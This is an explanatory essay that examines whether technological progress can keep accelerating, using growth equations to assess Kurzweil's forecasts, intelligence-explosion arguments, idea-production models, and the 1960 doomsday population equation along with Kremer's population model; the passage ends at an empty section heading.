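# Can technological progress keep accelerating, or must it level off?

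## What is claimed, and the mathematics needed to judge it

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with a given amount of labour, material and time. For most of history it was too slow for one generation to notice. Over the last two centuries it has been fast, and since the 1950s some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that it will become much faster. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology heading towards a "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could design a better successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer that growth usually stops because something runs out, such as room, energy, money or easy discoveries.

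The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) held that the pace of technical change doubles about every ten years. The blog post *The Accelerating Rate of Change* quotes him as expecting another twentieth century's worth of progress within 14 years, and then the same again in seven. If that series continued, a whole era's progress would eventually happen several times in one year, which is the strong form of the claim. Kurzweil even imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than today's, thinking a million times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour.

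A weaker form has more defenders among researchers today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a century of progress in a decade is likely once AI systems match human researchers, provided that developers keep scaling AI up. To illustrate that speed, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times faster. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, the moon landing in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

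Hardly anyone argues that growth can continue without any bound. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that feedback loops cannot accelerate forever. Kurzweil accepts that growth rates stay finite, however large they become. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Ord also points out that a speed-up need not change the shape of the curve. If technology would have followed the path A(t), speeding it up tenfold gives A(10t), which fits a decade of progress into each year and reaches the same ceiling sooner. A proof that progress must eventually level off would therefore refute neither the strong claim nor the weak one. Both depend on how far technology is from the ceiling and how quickly it can cover that distance.

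### The unit of progress

"A century in a decade" compares two speeds, so it needs a unit of progress. Kurzweil's is the "paradigm shift rate", which leaves open what to count. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that if progress doubles every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much of it as all of human history before 1992. The post treats this as absurd, an objection that has force only once the unit is fixed. The result is surely absurd for human knowledge or well-being, but it would be unremarkable for the number of transistors in the world, since anything that doubles every decade adds as much in the latest decade as in all earlier ones together.

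One possible measure of technological progress is output per person. In his lecture slides *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reports that average income per person in the United States has grown by 2.0% a year since about 1880. A century at that pace multiplies income by about 7.2. But income also rises when each worker gets more machinery, even without any new technique. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this measure, defining a century of progress as 100 years of productivity growth at 1.25% a year. That multiplies productivity by about 3.5, and doing the same in a decade would require growth of about 13% a year.

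Both measures weight each industry by its share of the economy, and that share can shrink as the industry improves. Farming has become so productive that it now makes up less than one percent of American GDP, so another revolution in farming would barely raise the total.

The performance of a single technology is easier to measure, but it is also much easier to choose a technology that fits the conclusion. According to Kurzweil, computer speed per dollar was doubling every year by 2001. At that rate it grows by a factor of 7.2 in less than three years, as much as the income measure grows in a hundred. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, similarly argued that the claim that progress was faster from 1985 to 2015 than in the previous thirty years may be true of information technology but false of energy and transport.

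Even within one technology, the choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord notes, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Counting milestones avoids the choice of scale but requires judging which milestones are important. In Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), the blogger Tim Urban proposed, half in jest, a "Die Progress Unit", which is enough change that a visitor from the past would die of shock. Urban estimated that one unit took hunter-gatherers over 100,000 years, farming societies about 12,000 years, and societies after the Industrial Revolution a couple of centuries. The series clearly accelerates, but nobody could check the figures.

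Productivity is probably the least bad of these measures for a claim about technology as a whole, because it covers the whole economy and statisticians compute it without deciding which inventions were great.

### Five shapes of growth

A is the level of technology, t is time in years, and dA/dt is the amount A gains per year. In the table, A always starts at 1 and at first grows by about 10% a year (k = 0.1). The double exponential uses c = 0.05, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of K = 100.

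| Shape | Equation | 5 years | 9 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = k | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 6 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | 148 |
| Double exponential | dA/dt = k e^(ct) A | 1.76 | 3.12 | 31 | 5.2 billion |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA² | 2 | 10 | none | none |
| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | 1.64 | 2.42 | 6.9 | 60 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 0.1. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant, here just under seven years.

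In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially. For example, it might start at 10% a year, reach 20% after about 14 years and 40% after about 28. Squaring a number at regular intervals also produces double exponential growth: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The numbers soon become enormous, but they remain finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth does have such a date. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), whose denominator reaches zero at t = 10. That date is called a finite-time singularity, and the table has no entries beyond it because the formula no longer describes the growth. The same happens for any equation dA/dt = kA^p with p greater than 1. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May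 Never Be Near*, contrasts 1/(1 − t) with 2^t to show that exponential growth, however steep, contains no singularity.

Walsh adds that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. That is correct, and it weakens any argument that relies only on growth being exponential. A logarithmic scale does not remove a finite-time singularity, though. Ord observes that if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm goes to infinity by the same date.

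Logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, is exponential growth with the growth rate multiplied by (1 − A/K), where A is the level of technology and K is its upper limit. While A is much smaller than K, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A nears K, the factor falls towards zero, and so does the growth rate.

This is why an analyst cannot distinguish an exponential from the start of an S-curve from early data alone. After 20 years the two differ by 6% in the table, and with a ceiling of 1,000 they would differ by 0.6%. The S-curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction of roughly A/K, while that fraction is small. An analyst whose figures are accurate to 10% will therefore see no sign of a ceiling until the technology has reached about a tenth of it. By then only about three more doubling times remain before the halfway mark, where growth in absolute terms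 begins to slow. The shortfall is even harder to detect in practice because the analyst has to estimate k from the same figures, and a slightly lower k hides it.

Kurzweil argues in turn that his doubters expect too little because they extrapolate from recent experience, and a short stretch of an exponential looks straight. Both warnings are sound, so a curve's fit to past data is weak evidence of how it will continue. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from somewhere else, such as physics or costs.

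### The equation for ideas

The shapes describe growth without explaining it. For an explanation most of the recent literature starts from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for the stepping-on-toes effect, in which people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and get in each other's way. With λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers produce 1.7 times as much, and a hundred times as many produce about 32 times as much.

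The exponent β (beta) stands for the fishing-out effect, the tendency of researchers to find the easy ideas first. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate, g:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Each time A doubles, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. MacAskill and Moorhouse use β = 2.4 for the whole economy, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the factor is a little over five. To keep the growth rate constant at λ = 0.75, the research force has to grow about ninefold for every doubling of technology.

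How can growth be steady at all, then? Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. L^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. For g to stay constant these two must cancel, so λn = βg, and

g = λn/β

With n = 4% a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's round figure for the past century, this gives 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology grows faster for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the research force, and g falls back.

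*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), a review article that shares its title with the later slides, treats this relation as the essence of the theory: long-run growth is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns. Percentage growth therefore continues only if the research force keeps growing, however large it already is. If n falls to zero, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

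The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For the whole economy, the figures above give r = 0.31, so doubling all the research ever done would improve technology by about 24%.

The ratio r determines how growth behaves when better technology itself supplies the researchers. Ord considers AI systems that do research, where A is their efficiency and a fixed stock of computers, C, runs C × A of them. Replacing L with C × A changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. The economy-wide value of r is 0.31, far below 1, so runaway improvement would require a field of technology with much better returns than average.

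λ and β are hard to tell apart in historical data because the number of researchers grew while ideas were getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues get a β of 3.1 when they set λ to 1 instead of 0.75. A more basic problem is that diminishing returns in this equation never stop A from growing, which Ord calls a by-product of the equation's simple form. Anyone who uses the equation to ask whether progress must level off has to add a ceiling on A separately.

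### Bottlenecks

The equation also treats research as one kind of work, when some parts of it may speed up far more than others. Suppose a project takes two years, one spent thinking and one spent growing cells in a laboratory. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take a year, so it would be only twice as fast.

In general, if a share f of the time speeds up by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

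1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Making a century's progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which requires at least 90% of the work to accelerate. Making a century's progress four times in one year is a 400-fold speed-up, which requires at least 99.75% of the work to accelerate.

The formula assumes that the project still needs the same year in the laboratory. Real researchers can rearrange their work to use more of whatever has become plentiful. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, the inputs combine like the parts of a bicycle, and extra wheels are useless without frames. Below 1, the scarce input still caps output, however plentiful the other becomes. At 1, there is no cap, but each addition of the plentiful input raises output less than the one before. Above 1, enough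 of the plentiful input can replace the scarce one entirely.

Small differences in σ matter a great deal when σ is just below 1. Suppose thinking and laboratory work start out equally important and only thinking increases. In the standard formula, if σ is 0.5, output is limited to twice its starting level, the same limit as in the two-year project. If σ is 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting level, which is too high to matter for most purposes.

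MacAskill and Moorhouse include physical inputs in one version of their model, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3. Their formula for combining the two fixes σ at exactly 1. A millionfold increase in thinking, with no new laboratories, then raises effective research about 16,000-fold. In such a model, a shortage of laboratories can't stop progress, whatever the weights, so their case against a hard cap has to rest on separate arguments. They argue that AI researchers would design far better experiments, reuse existing data, and simulate much of what now needs a laboratory.

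## Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century

In January 2001 Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress around 2000. He based the prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He says the law holds for every evolutionary process, in which he includes both biological evolution and technology.

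Kurzweil argues that progress accelerates through feedback, because an evolutionary process uses what it produced at one stage to create the next. DNA gave early organisms a way to record their designs, so evolution could build on them, and engineers now use existing computers to design new ones. Each stage supplies better tools, so the next stage arrives sooner and the pace rises exponentially. He also argues that people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but he expects a new method to take over each time.

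Feedback can produce exponential growth, but it can also produce hyperbolic growth or growth that is slower than exponential, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. Kurzweil relies on historical data to settle which kind applies.

The human genome is one of his better cases. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and that sceptics expected the whole job to take a century or more. If output doubles every year, the job is finished in the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Linear extrapolation failed badly, but this was one technology in a phase of rapid improvement, and the law is supposed to cover technology as a whole.

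### The arithmetic

Kurzweil assumes that the overall pace of progress doubles every ten years. His figure of 20,000 years follows if each decade counts at the pace it reaches in its final year. The first decade of the century then runs at twice the pace of 2000, the next at four times, and the last at 1,024 times:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method explains his claim that a hundred years of progress will take only 25 calendar years. The first decade brings 20 years of progress and the second brings 40. The next five years, at eight times the old pace, bring another 40.

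This overstates the total, because the pace reaches its closing value only when the decade ends. If the pace rises smoothly, the century holds

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

and the first 25 years hold 67 years of progress instead of 100. The correction is too small to matter to Kurzweil's argument. The length of time for which the doubling continues matters far more, because half of the total falls in the final decade. Brand, in *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk by Kurzweil, gives 10,000 years of change for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100. If the pace stopped rising in 2050 and then stayed at 32 times its level in 2000, the century would hold only about 2,050 years of progress, a tenth of the forecast.

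Kurzweil also concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, each year of the new century brings 1,024 times (ten doublings) as much progress as the corresponding year of the twentieth. His 2001 essay equated the twentieth century's progress with about 25 years at the pace of 2000, so in *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he expected four twentieth centuries' worth of progress in the next 25 years. His 2005 book lowers the figure to 20 years. A steady ten-year doubling gives 20 if each decade is counted at the rate reached at its end, and 14.4 if growth is smooth.

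Tim Urban's 2015 essay for Wait But Why, which Gizmodo Australia republished, describes what Kurzweil expected after the blocks of 14 and seven years that end in 2014 and 2021. According to Urban, Kurzweil expected a twentieth century's worth of progress "multiple times in the same year" a couple of decades later, and eventually "in less than one month".

If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, it does reach those speeds, and we can calculate when. The pace in any year is 2^((year − 2000)/10) times the pace in 2000. Making two twentieth centuries of progress in a year would take about 40 times the 2000 pace if the twentieth century was worth 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, or about 29 times if it was worth 14.4.

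| | Each decade at its closing pace | Smooth growth |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from 2000 to 2025 | 100 years | 67 years |
| Progress from 2000 to 2100 | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
| Worth of the twentieth century | 20 years | 14.4 years |
| One twentieth century a year | 2043 | 2038 |
| Two twentieth centuries a year | 2053 | 2048 |
| One twentieth century a month | 2079 | 2074 |

Urban's "couple decades" after 2021 would be about 2041. For the pace of progress to reach twice the twentieth century's total each year by then, it would have to double about every eight years on average, so the doubling time would have to shrink. Kurzweil claims that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but his 20,000-year figure requires only ordinary exponential growth of about 7% a year in the pace of progress.

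The intervals of 14 and seven years can also be misread. The historian Michael Bess objects, in *Appendix L*, that the series soon becomes absurd if taken literally. That is certainly true if each interval is half the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28. The world would then complete infinitely many twentieth centuries' worth of progress by 2028, which is a finite-time singularity. But a steady doubling of the pace does not halve the intervals. With smooth growth, successive blocks of 20 years of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals shrink more and more gradually, and total progress remains finite at every date.

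Measured by income, Kurzweil's timetable has clearly failed, because the two blocks of progress due by 2021 did not arrive. Income is a fair measure because Kurzweil applies his law to the size of the economy as well as to knowledge. On Jones's figures, a century multiplies American income per person by about 7.2. To repeat that between 2000 and 2014, income would have had to grow by about 15% a year, and to repeat it again by 2021, by about 33% a year. It actually grew by about 2% a year or less. Official statistics probably miss some of the value of better digital products, but it is hard to believe that they missed a fiftyfold rise in income. Progress could still accelerate later from some new cause, but that claim would need its own argument, because the trend Kurzweil extrapolated does not appear in the data.

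### The model behind the law

Kurzweil's mathematical argument concerns computing. V is the power of computers per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution is W = W₀e^(abt). This is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, so it does not match Kurzweil's data. He found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

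To make the growth rate rise, he adds N, the world's spending on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially on its own: N = N₀e^(ct). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is spending multiplied by power per dollar:

dW/dt = bNV = k e^(ct) W, where k = abN₀

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is k e^(ct), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

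W = W₀ exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential. The formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay instead raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t. The exponents multiply, so the formula reduces to exp(Ct²), in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) also gives exp(Ct²) and calls it double exponential. Kurzweil had already corrected the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

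Suppose the growth rate of knowledge starts at 10% and reaches 20% after 14 years. Over 50 years, knowledge grows roughly 3.5 billionfold if the rate keeps doubling every 14 years, but about 1.1 millionfold if it keeps rising by ten percentage points every 14 years.

In the correct solution, the growth rate is always proportional to spending, N. If spending is constant, growth is exponential, and if spending rises and then levels off, so does the growth rate. The feedback between computers and knowledge produces only ordinary exponential growth, so the second exponential comes entirely from the assumption that spending rises forever.

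Kurzweil's own figures suggest that the model greatly exaggerates what spending can do. For the twentieth century he fits computations per second per thousand dollars with

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In this formula the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over a century, or about 1.2% a year. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold. Yet Kurzweil describes the computer industry of the 1940s as a handful of projects and puts its revenue in 2005 at more than a trillion dollars. Even if those early projects had cost a billion dollars a year, surely an overestimate, spending rose a thousandfold while the fitted growth rate roughly doubled.

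The fishing-out effect is a likely reason. In the notation of Jones's equation, Kurzweil's model sets λ = 1 and β = 0, so researchers never get in each other's way and improvements never become harder to find. With any β above zero, exponentially growing effort eventually yields steady exponential growth rather than double exponential growth. Rescher's law, an older rule of thumb that Sandberg cites, is more pessimistic. It holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment, so exponential spending would produce linear progress. The same spending can thus lead to double exponential, exponential or linear growth, depending on how quickly discoveries get harder, and the law of accelerating returns has no term for this increasing difficulty.

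Sandberg also raises the opposite difficulty, that Kurzweil's model makes spending rise on its own schedule even though better technology makes the economy richer and so able to spend more. If spending, N, grows in proportion to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW². Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning that W becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil's model avoids this only because he set the path of spending independently of W.

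He discussed such feedback with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As Sandberg recounts, Moravec first supposed that computer speed rises exponentially with knowledge and that computers alone produce the knowledge. That gives dW/dt = e^W, which has a finite-time singularity. Moravec thought this far too optimistic, but found that much weaker feedback leads to a singularity as well. Kurzweil, who doubts that knowledge can become infinite, replied that he saw no theoretical reason for a power of W above 1. He proposed a smaller addition:

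dW/dt = W(1 + ln W)

The logarithm comes from an argument about networks. Kurzweil reasons that doubling the size of the internet raises its value to each user but does not double it, so he takes that value to grow with the logarithm of the number of users. If W starts at 1, the solution is W = exp(e^t − 1), which is another double exponential, this time without any spending term. If the logarithm is squared, so that dW/dt = W(1 + (ln W)²), the solution becomes exp(tan t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2. Sandberg notes that any power of the logarithm above 1 also produces a singularity. A century of data on computer prices is too noisy to show whether that power is 1 or 1.1, so the choice between a double exponential and a singularity rests on Kurzweil's judgement that infinite knowledge is implausible.

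### The milestone charts

Kurzweil argues that acceleration is universal, not limited to computing, using a series of charts in his 2005 book. For each milestone in the history of life and technology, he plots how long ago it happened against the time that passed before the next one, on logarithmic scales. The milestones range from the origin of life, followed two billion years later by the first complex cells, to the personal computer, followed 14 years later by the World Wide Web. The Cambrian explosion, the first primates, agriculture, writing and the Industrial Revolution lie in between. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration from biology into technology.

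A straight line on this kind of chart, however, describes hyperbolic growth, not a pace that doubles every ten years. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later, about halfway to the present. The personal computer appeared about 30 years before the book, and the Web followed 14 years later, again about halfway. In this pattern, a milestone 1,000 years ago would lead to others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before the present. The singularity therefore falls on the date when Kurzweil drew the chart.

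If the rate of progress had doubled steadily every ten years, major innovations that came five years apart in 2000 would have come more than five million years apart in 1800. Yet Kurzweil estimates that a major shift took a century or two around the year 1000. So even if the charts are accurate, they do not support the doubling time behind the 20,000-year forecast.

The line also has a more mundane explanation. Each milestone on a historical list falls between the previous one and today, so the gap between the two can't be longer than the time from the previous one to today. If the list includes more and more events as it approaches the present, the points will follow the diagonal. Someone who listed the memorable events of their own life, with a few from childhood, several from last year and one from this morning, would get much the same line even though their life hadn't accelerated. The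 logarithmic scales also make departures from the line look small. On a chart that covers eight or more powers of ten, a gap that is wrong by a factor of two moves a point by less than a twentieth of the chart's height.

Sandberg gives reasons to expect this bias. More information survives about recent times, recent events seem more dramatic to people who lived through them, and it is easy to unintentionally choose events that fit one's expectations. The entries on Kurzweil's chart also become narrower towards the present, going from the appearance of mammals or reptiles to individual inventions. A palaeontologist who divided the history of mammals as finely as Kurzweil divides the history of computing would find many milestones there.

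Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient events. He combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend, with a thicker line because the sources disagree about dates. He also cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who grouped the events on such lists into 28 "canonical milestones" that follow the same line. This evidence answers the charge well but does little to address the problem of recency, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from the twentieth or twenty-first century. Averaging the lists removes the errors on which they differ, but any bias they share remains.

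Modis instead concluded from the milestones that change is now about as rapid as it will ever be and will soon begin to slow. He assumed that the jump in complexity at each milestone was inversely proportional to the time until the next one, so that closely spaced milestones count as larger jumps. A single logistic curve best fit the resulting growth, and it placed the present about halfway up, where growth is fastest. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the pace was doubling every decade. Modis responded by criticizing Kurzweil's method and the general assumption that technology accelerates, and by questioning whether the data were independent. If the compilers of the fifteen lists borrowed from one another, the lists provide much less evidence than fifteen independent ones would.

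Modis's own fit deserves little more confidence. He derives complexity from the spacing of the milestones, so if the lists include too many recent events, his curve is also too steep near the present. The crucial part of the curve, near its supposed midpoint, also depends on a handful of events from recent centuries.

Sandberg's review describes other attempts to fit curves to historical turning points, and their results differ widely. D. J. LePoire fitted logistic curves to the progress of physics and found a midpoint around 1925, which would mean that physics has been slowing since then. Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for "mindsteps", fundamental changes in human thought, whose dates converge on 2053, but he had only five data points. Laurent Nottale and colleagues found a pattern in Western economic crises that converges around 2080. Robert Aunger, who studied how societies and other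 systems control flows of energy, found that the gaps between transitions shrank for most of history but stopped shrinking about a century ago. Because these methods are so similar, the differences probably come from the choice of events and curve.

### Kurzweil on physical limits

Kurzweil does not believe that the doubling can continue forever. He discusses the example of rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grow exponentially until food and space run out, but argues that an evolutionary process draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing order of the process, which gives each stage better tools than the last. The other is the variety of the surrounding world, which in technology consists of human ingenuity and changing markets.

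Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. In his models, civilisation will not approach that limit this century, but he writes that it will become an issue "within a couple of centuries". If the pace of progress doubled every ten years, it would rise about a millionfold in 200 years, and that period would bring some 15 million years of progress at the pace of 2000. Sandberg describes a limit on any growth that needs physical resources. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and its use of resources must eventually grow more slowly than exponentially.

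These limits are too distant to affect the forecast for 2100. Kurzweil's own equations imply a nearer one. They require spending on computation to keep rising exponentially, but he does not list money among the resources he considers relatively unbounded. Spending on computation can grow faster than the economy only until it takes up the whole economy. After that, it can grow no faster than the economy does, which limits how fast growth in computing power can accelerate.

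## The equation that predicted infinite population on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, four decades before Kurzweil's essay, *Science* published a forecast of a finite-time singularity in human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Yet the equation had matched earlier populations well, and economists later found a plausible reason why. Some forecasters now argue that AI could restart the same process.

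### Fitting the hyperbola

Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They started from the usual model in population biology, in which crowding lowers the growth rate and numbers follow an S-curve, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. People can communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger population may be better at making a living from nature. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. If N is the number of people, their equation is

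dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where a and k are positive constants. The exponent is greater than 1, so N reaches infinity at a finite date. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and looked for the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The typical error was 7%. The end date was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

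The table compares the formula's population figures for the start of each year with other estimates. The estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last is the United Nations figure in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
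| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.23 billion |

The forecast did well for thirty years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population fell behind it only from about 1993. The gap then widened fast, and by the start of 2025 the formula gave a figure nearly twelve times the actual population.

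The equation would have failed by November 2026 even with unlimited food and space. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, which is 1.5% a year in 1960 and 53% at the start of 2025. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of humanity, so if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The equation passes that rate in late 2022.

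Von Foerster and colleagues argued for birth control. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Their formula gives one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before the population becomes infinite. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children.

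They also claimed that the date was stable, and that Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years from the evidence available in her time. Later data do not support this. Yakovenko refitted the curve with figures up to 2023 and found a singularity in 2030, but the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. A curve that accelerates more slowly fits the data before 1700. It reaches infinity in 3130 and would put today's population at 0.8 billion. A forecaster in 1700 with these figures would therefore have missed the predicted date of 2026 by eleven centuries. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

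### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper explained only loosely why having more people should help. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact account by combining two older ideas. The first is that a larger population invents more. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, because any number of people can share an idea, while a field can feed only so many. It also costs no more to invent something for a billion users than for a thousand. The second idea, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology leads to more people rather than richer people, because the population grows until incomes fall back to their old level.

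The hyperbola follows in a few steps. P is the population, A is the level of technology, and land is fixed. Output is

Y = A P^(1−s)

where s is the share of output that goes to land. Since s is above zero, doubling the number of workers on the same land less than doubles the harvest. Output per person is A P^(−s). If Malthus is right, this stays constant, so P^s must rise in proportion to A. Each 1% improvement in technology then supports a population 1/s percent larger. Kremer suggests a third as a generous value for s, which gives 3%.

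Inventions are proportional to the number of people, so the growth rate of A is cP, where c is a constant for inventiveness. The population grows 1/s times as fast:

dP/dt = (c/s) P²

Starting from a population P₀, the solution is

P = P₀ / (1 − (c/s) P₀ t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = s/(cP₀). This is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1.

The derivation assumes that ideas never get harder to find. If Jones's equation for ideas replaces the simple one, the population's growth rate is proportional to P^(λ − sβ), so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than sβ. MacAskill and Moorhouse use modern estimates of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With those values and s = 1/3, the exponent is −0.05, so growth is very slightly slower than exponential and there is no singularity. In a version of the model that includes capital, Kremer uses a land share of 0.1, which raises the exponent to 0.51 and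 does lead to a singularity. The theory shows how hyperbolic growth could arise, but whether it does depends on numbers that nobody knows well for the ancient world.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Annual population growth rose with population, by about half a percentage point per additional billion people, and the fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the model requires. In the simplest regression, population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. But most of that variation comes from recent centuries, and when Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%.

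The same pattern could also arise if technology sped up by itself, regardless of population. Kremer calculated that, in that case, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold, and nothing close to that happened in the twentieth century.

Kremer's most original test uses regions that lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and the rising sea covered the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced fastest. Kremer set the model's growth constant to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and used it to calculate the other regions' densities.

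| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 24. Kremer adds Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Including it lowers the probability to 1 in 120.

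The order is striking, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, soil and native plants and animals. The model fits the amounts less well than the order. Its density for the Americas is six times too low, and it matches the Old World only with a growth constant about six times as large as the one Kremer's regressions imply. The comparison supports the claim that isolated small populations invent less, but it provides little evidence about whether growth followed a hyperbola.

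### When output stopped turning into people

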